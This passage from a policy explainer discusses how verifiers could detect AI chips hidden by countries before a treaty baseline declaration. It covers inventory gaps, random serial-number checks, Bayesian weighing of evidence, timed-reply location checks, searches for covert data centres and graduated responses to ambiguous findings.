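The gap is as large as the stock that the search in Plan A would miss. But if the verifier knows the expected stock only to within 5%, or 100,000 chips, the true stock could be anywhere from 1.9 million to 2.1 million, and the gap anywhere from −70,000 to 130,000. A negative gap would mean that the country had declared more chips than it owned. If the true stock falls within that range 95% of the time, a country that declared every chip would still show a gap of 30,000 or more in over a quarter of cases.

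The total therefore cannot reveal a hidden stock of 30,000 chips. Its error would have to fall below 1.5% to do so, and acquisition figures are unlikely to be that accurate. US export filings record the chips shipped to a customer over the years, but not which ones are still there. Avellar and Grunewald add that American rules do not generally require owners to keep inventory logs. Only data centres with a special authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

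Smaller balances, such as one for each firm, can reveal hidden chips that the national balance misses. If a single firm bought 60,000 chips and hid half of them, a 5% error in its figures would be 3,000, and the missing 30,000 would be obvious. But if 100 firms with 20,000 chips each hid 300, each firm's gap would be too small to distinguish from the 5% error of 1,000.

Inspectors need serial numbers to find such gaps, so that they can look for particular chips instead of estimating totals. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at each stage from manufacture to destruction. If 1.5% of the chips on the manufacturers' lists are hidden, a random sample of 200 has a 95% chance of including at least one hidden chip.

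However, a chip that inspectors cannot find may be lost rather than hidden. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers and a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers, and some honest owners will have lost track of theirs. If 1% of chips are missing for innocent reasons, a sample of 200 would include about two missing chips in an honest country and about five in a country that also hides 1.5% of its chips. Chance could easily produce that difference. In a sample of 2,000, the numbers would be about 20 and 50, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce.

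This method covers only chips on a list that the verifier trusts. Chips that a country makes for itself might never be listed. A smuggled chip is listed under its first buyer's name, so the search would start in the wrong country.

### How much one sign should count

Since nearly every trace has an innocent explanation, a verifier has to judge how much each one adds to the suspicion. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

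new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if chips are hidden ÷ chance of the sign if they are not)

If ten of 100 countries in the same position are hiding chips, the initial suspicion about any one of them is 10%. If clustered write-offs appear in 80% of the countries that hide chips and 20% of the others, they will appear in eight of the ten hiding chips and 18 of the 90 honest ones. Eight of the 26 countries with clustered write-offs are then hiding chips, so the suspicion about each rises to 31%, and an accusation based on this evidence alone would be wrong more than two thirds of the time.

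A second sign of equal strength raises the suspicion much further, but only if it is independent.

| Evidence, starting from a suspicion of 10% | New suspicion |
|---|---|
| One sign, four times likelier if chips are hidden | 31% |
| The same sign, reported again from the same source | 31% |
| Two independent signs of this strength | 64% |
| Three independent signs of this strength | 88% |

Suppose a freight agent tells both a newspaper and an intelligence service that servers left a data centre at night. The verifier receives two reports, but both are wrong if the agent was mistaken. Once the verifier has the newspaper story, the intelligence report is just as likely to arrive whether or not anyone hid chips, so it doesn't change the odds that someone did. The electricity company's figures for the site would be much better evidence, because the agent's mistake could not have affected them.

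Many signs fall between these cases. A surge in orders and a surge in payments to chip sellers come from different records but reflect the same purchases. Once the verifier knows about the orders, the payments might be only 1.5 times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. They would then raise the probability that it is true from 31% to 40%.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. If four fifths of countries that hide chips show clustered write-offs, the probability that a country without them is hiding chips falls from 10% to under 3%. The absence of whistleblowers is much weaker evidence, because they are rare even when there is something to report. If they come forward in 5% of countries that hide chips and in 0.5% of honest ones, a single whistleblower raises the probability from 10% to 53%, while hearing from none lowers it only to 9.6%.

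Nobody has measured these percentages for a chip agreement. The comparison with unaffected owners helps estimate one of them, the chance of seeing the sign in an honest country. During a worldwide boom, perhaps half of all honest countries would show a surge in orders. If 80% of cheating countries would too, a surge is 1.6 times as likely in a cheating country as in an honest one, and seeing it raises the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to only 15%.

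Governments will also start with different estimates of how likely it is that a country moved chips before its declaration. A rival that starts at 30% reaches 63% after the first sign, while an ally that starts at 2% reaches about 8%. They may agree on every fact about the write-offs and still disagree about what to do, which is a good reason to settle in advance which findings lead to an inspection.

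### What location checks can do

Some newer AI chips can help to prove where they are. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, the chip answers with a secret key that only it should hold, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time ÷ 2

A reply in 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

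*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the most robust and feasible way to verify locations is a central system of timed-reply checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. Tavenner reports that across more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

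CSET expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Several matter especially before a baseline declaration. The checks miss chips in transit or storage, where a stockpile would be, because a chip in a crate cannot respond. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also make another device respond in that chip's place.

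The checks help least with older chips. Nvidia's version will reportedly start with its Blackwell generation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says remote location checks would need newly made chips or an extra processor beside each existing one. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, so software updates might add the checks to some chips already in use. But owners would have to install the update, and those who want to hide their chips would not. A timely reply can clear a chip of suspicion, but a missing reply is weak evidence of hiding because old, broken and unplugged chips would also fail to reply.

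In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in their hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. It might eventually help with older chip models, but inspectors would have to record each chip's fingerprint before the chip disappeared.

For chips in storage, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which an inspectorate would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby office. An owner whose chips had gone abroad would struggle to get one back in time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, although they acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a chip with another chip's number. But CSET's researchers found that checks by mail were not secure enough, and that only timed replies and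 physical inspections met all four of their criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). CSET's caution seems justified if a government could make convincing replicas, but return requests would still catch an owner who had not prepared any.

Any method requires someone to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends making one body responsible for that record, even when a chip changes hands several times. A record that existed before treaty talks began would be very useful for checking the first declaration.

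The US Congress may soon create part of a record of where chips were before a declaration. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a way to detect diversion, such as a location check or an on-site audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reports that legislators were negotiating the bill in November as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that it calls for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice. For a treaty, the larger gap is that the bill covers only exports, so it would not create records of chips that American companies use at home or that China makes for itself.

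### Hidden data centres and the people who run them

Governments could also search for hidden data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says tracking chips would probably be more reliable, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a search could miss covert sites and small data centres can be used together. It adds that chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate.

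Under this approach, inspectors locate the chips once, through declarations and visits or at the factory, and then use cameras or location checks to make sure they stay where they are. This is hardest to do at the baseline declaration, because chips sold before tracking began may already be somewhere nobody listed. Searching for buildings is therefore still necessary as a second line of evidence, and the same report recommends doing both.

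Harack and colleagues think governments can learn broadly what a rival is doing, including its investments in computing and power supply, without its cooperation. They do not expect outside observation to provide reliable detail about what the computers are doing. So a satellite image may show that a country built a 50-megawatt data centre during the notice period, but the owner could still claim that the building serves ordinary cloud customers.

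Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would notice forbidden work at a declared site 90% of the time but would find a hidden site only 20% of the time, a cheat will build a hidden site, and the real chance of detection is close to 20%. Spending more on monitoring declared sites would then achieve almost nothing.

Hidden sites need staff, and three of the six verification methods Baker and colleagues describe depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. These need no new technology, so governments could use them from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

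Insiders may or may not expose a hidden site, depending on how many people know about it and how likely each is to report it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 39% with 50 people and over 99% with 500. But if a government chooses loyal staff and threatens their families, the chance per person may be 0.1%, which lowers the total for 500 people to 39%. Dispersing or relocating chips involves drivers, landlords and technicians who were not chosen for loyalty, so these moves are more likely to be reported than a reserve that never leaves a military warehouse.

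Interviews can produce evidence even when nobody wants to confess. If three technicians separately describe how they dismantled a cluster in October, inspectors can compare the dates, the number of lorries and the names of the people present. Witnesses who agree on every detail may have rehearsed, because honest witnesses will disagree about some. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors might help but warn that governments could abuse them. Whistleblowers also need protection from the state they report on, preferably including a confidential channel narrow enough not to expose unrelated company secrets.

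### Acting on an ambiguous finding

A 31% probability that chips were hidden is too high to ignore but too low to justify a penalty. Baker and colleagues list responses that a verifier could try in turn, each more burdensome than the last: asking for clarification, investigating a specific point, applying more intrusive checks in a limited area, demanding a temporary halt at particular clusters, or imposing a partial penalty.

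Requests for clarification work best when they are specific. "Explain your write-offs" invites a general answer. If inspectors instead list 3,000 serial numbers and ask for the scrap dealer's name and the date of each collection, they get claims they can check with somebody else. The owner's response is also evidence, because firms with an innocent explanation can usually supply at least some of the records quickly, though a small company with poor bookkeeping may take as long as a guilty one.

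If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can visit, but they should decide beforehand what a visit would prove. Suppose a visit would find hidden chips 60% of the time if there were any. If it finds none, the probability that chips are hidden falls from 31% to 15%, which is still above the original 10%. A refusal to allow the visit is easier to act on because, as Baker and colleagues note, an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures, so the other parties need not prove what is inside the building.

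Inspectors may also have to work out whether a company, its government or a cloud provider's customer was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, since they should usually notice a violation before an international inspector does. A government that reports a missing cluster unprompted is probably not responsible for its disappearance. If foreign inspectors find the cluster first, the government has to explain why it didn't find it before they did.

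Letting an owner correct its declaration is often the easiest way to resolve a discrepancy, provided that inspectors match the new entries to the missing chips. Suppose an owner who cannot account for 3,000 chips reports finding 3,000 in a storeroom. If the serial numbers match those on the inspectors' list, the discrepancy is probably resolved. If they are different, the owner has declared 3,000 chips that inspectors didn't know about, and the original 3,000 are still missing.
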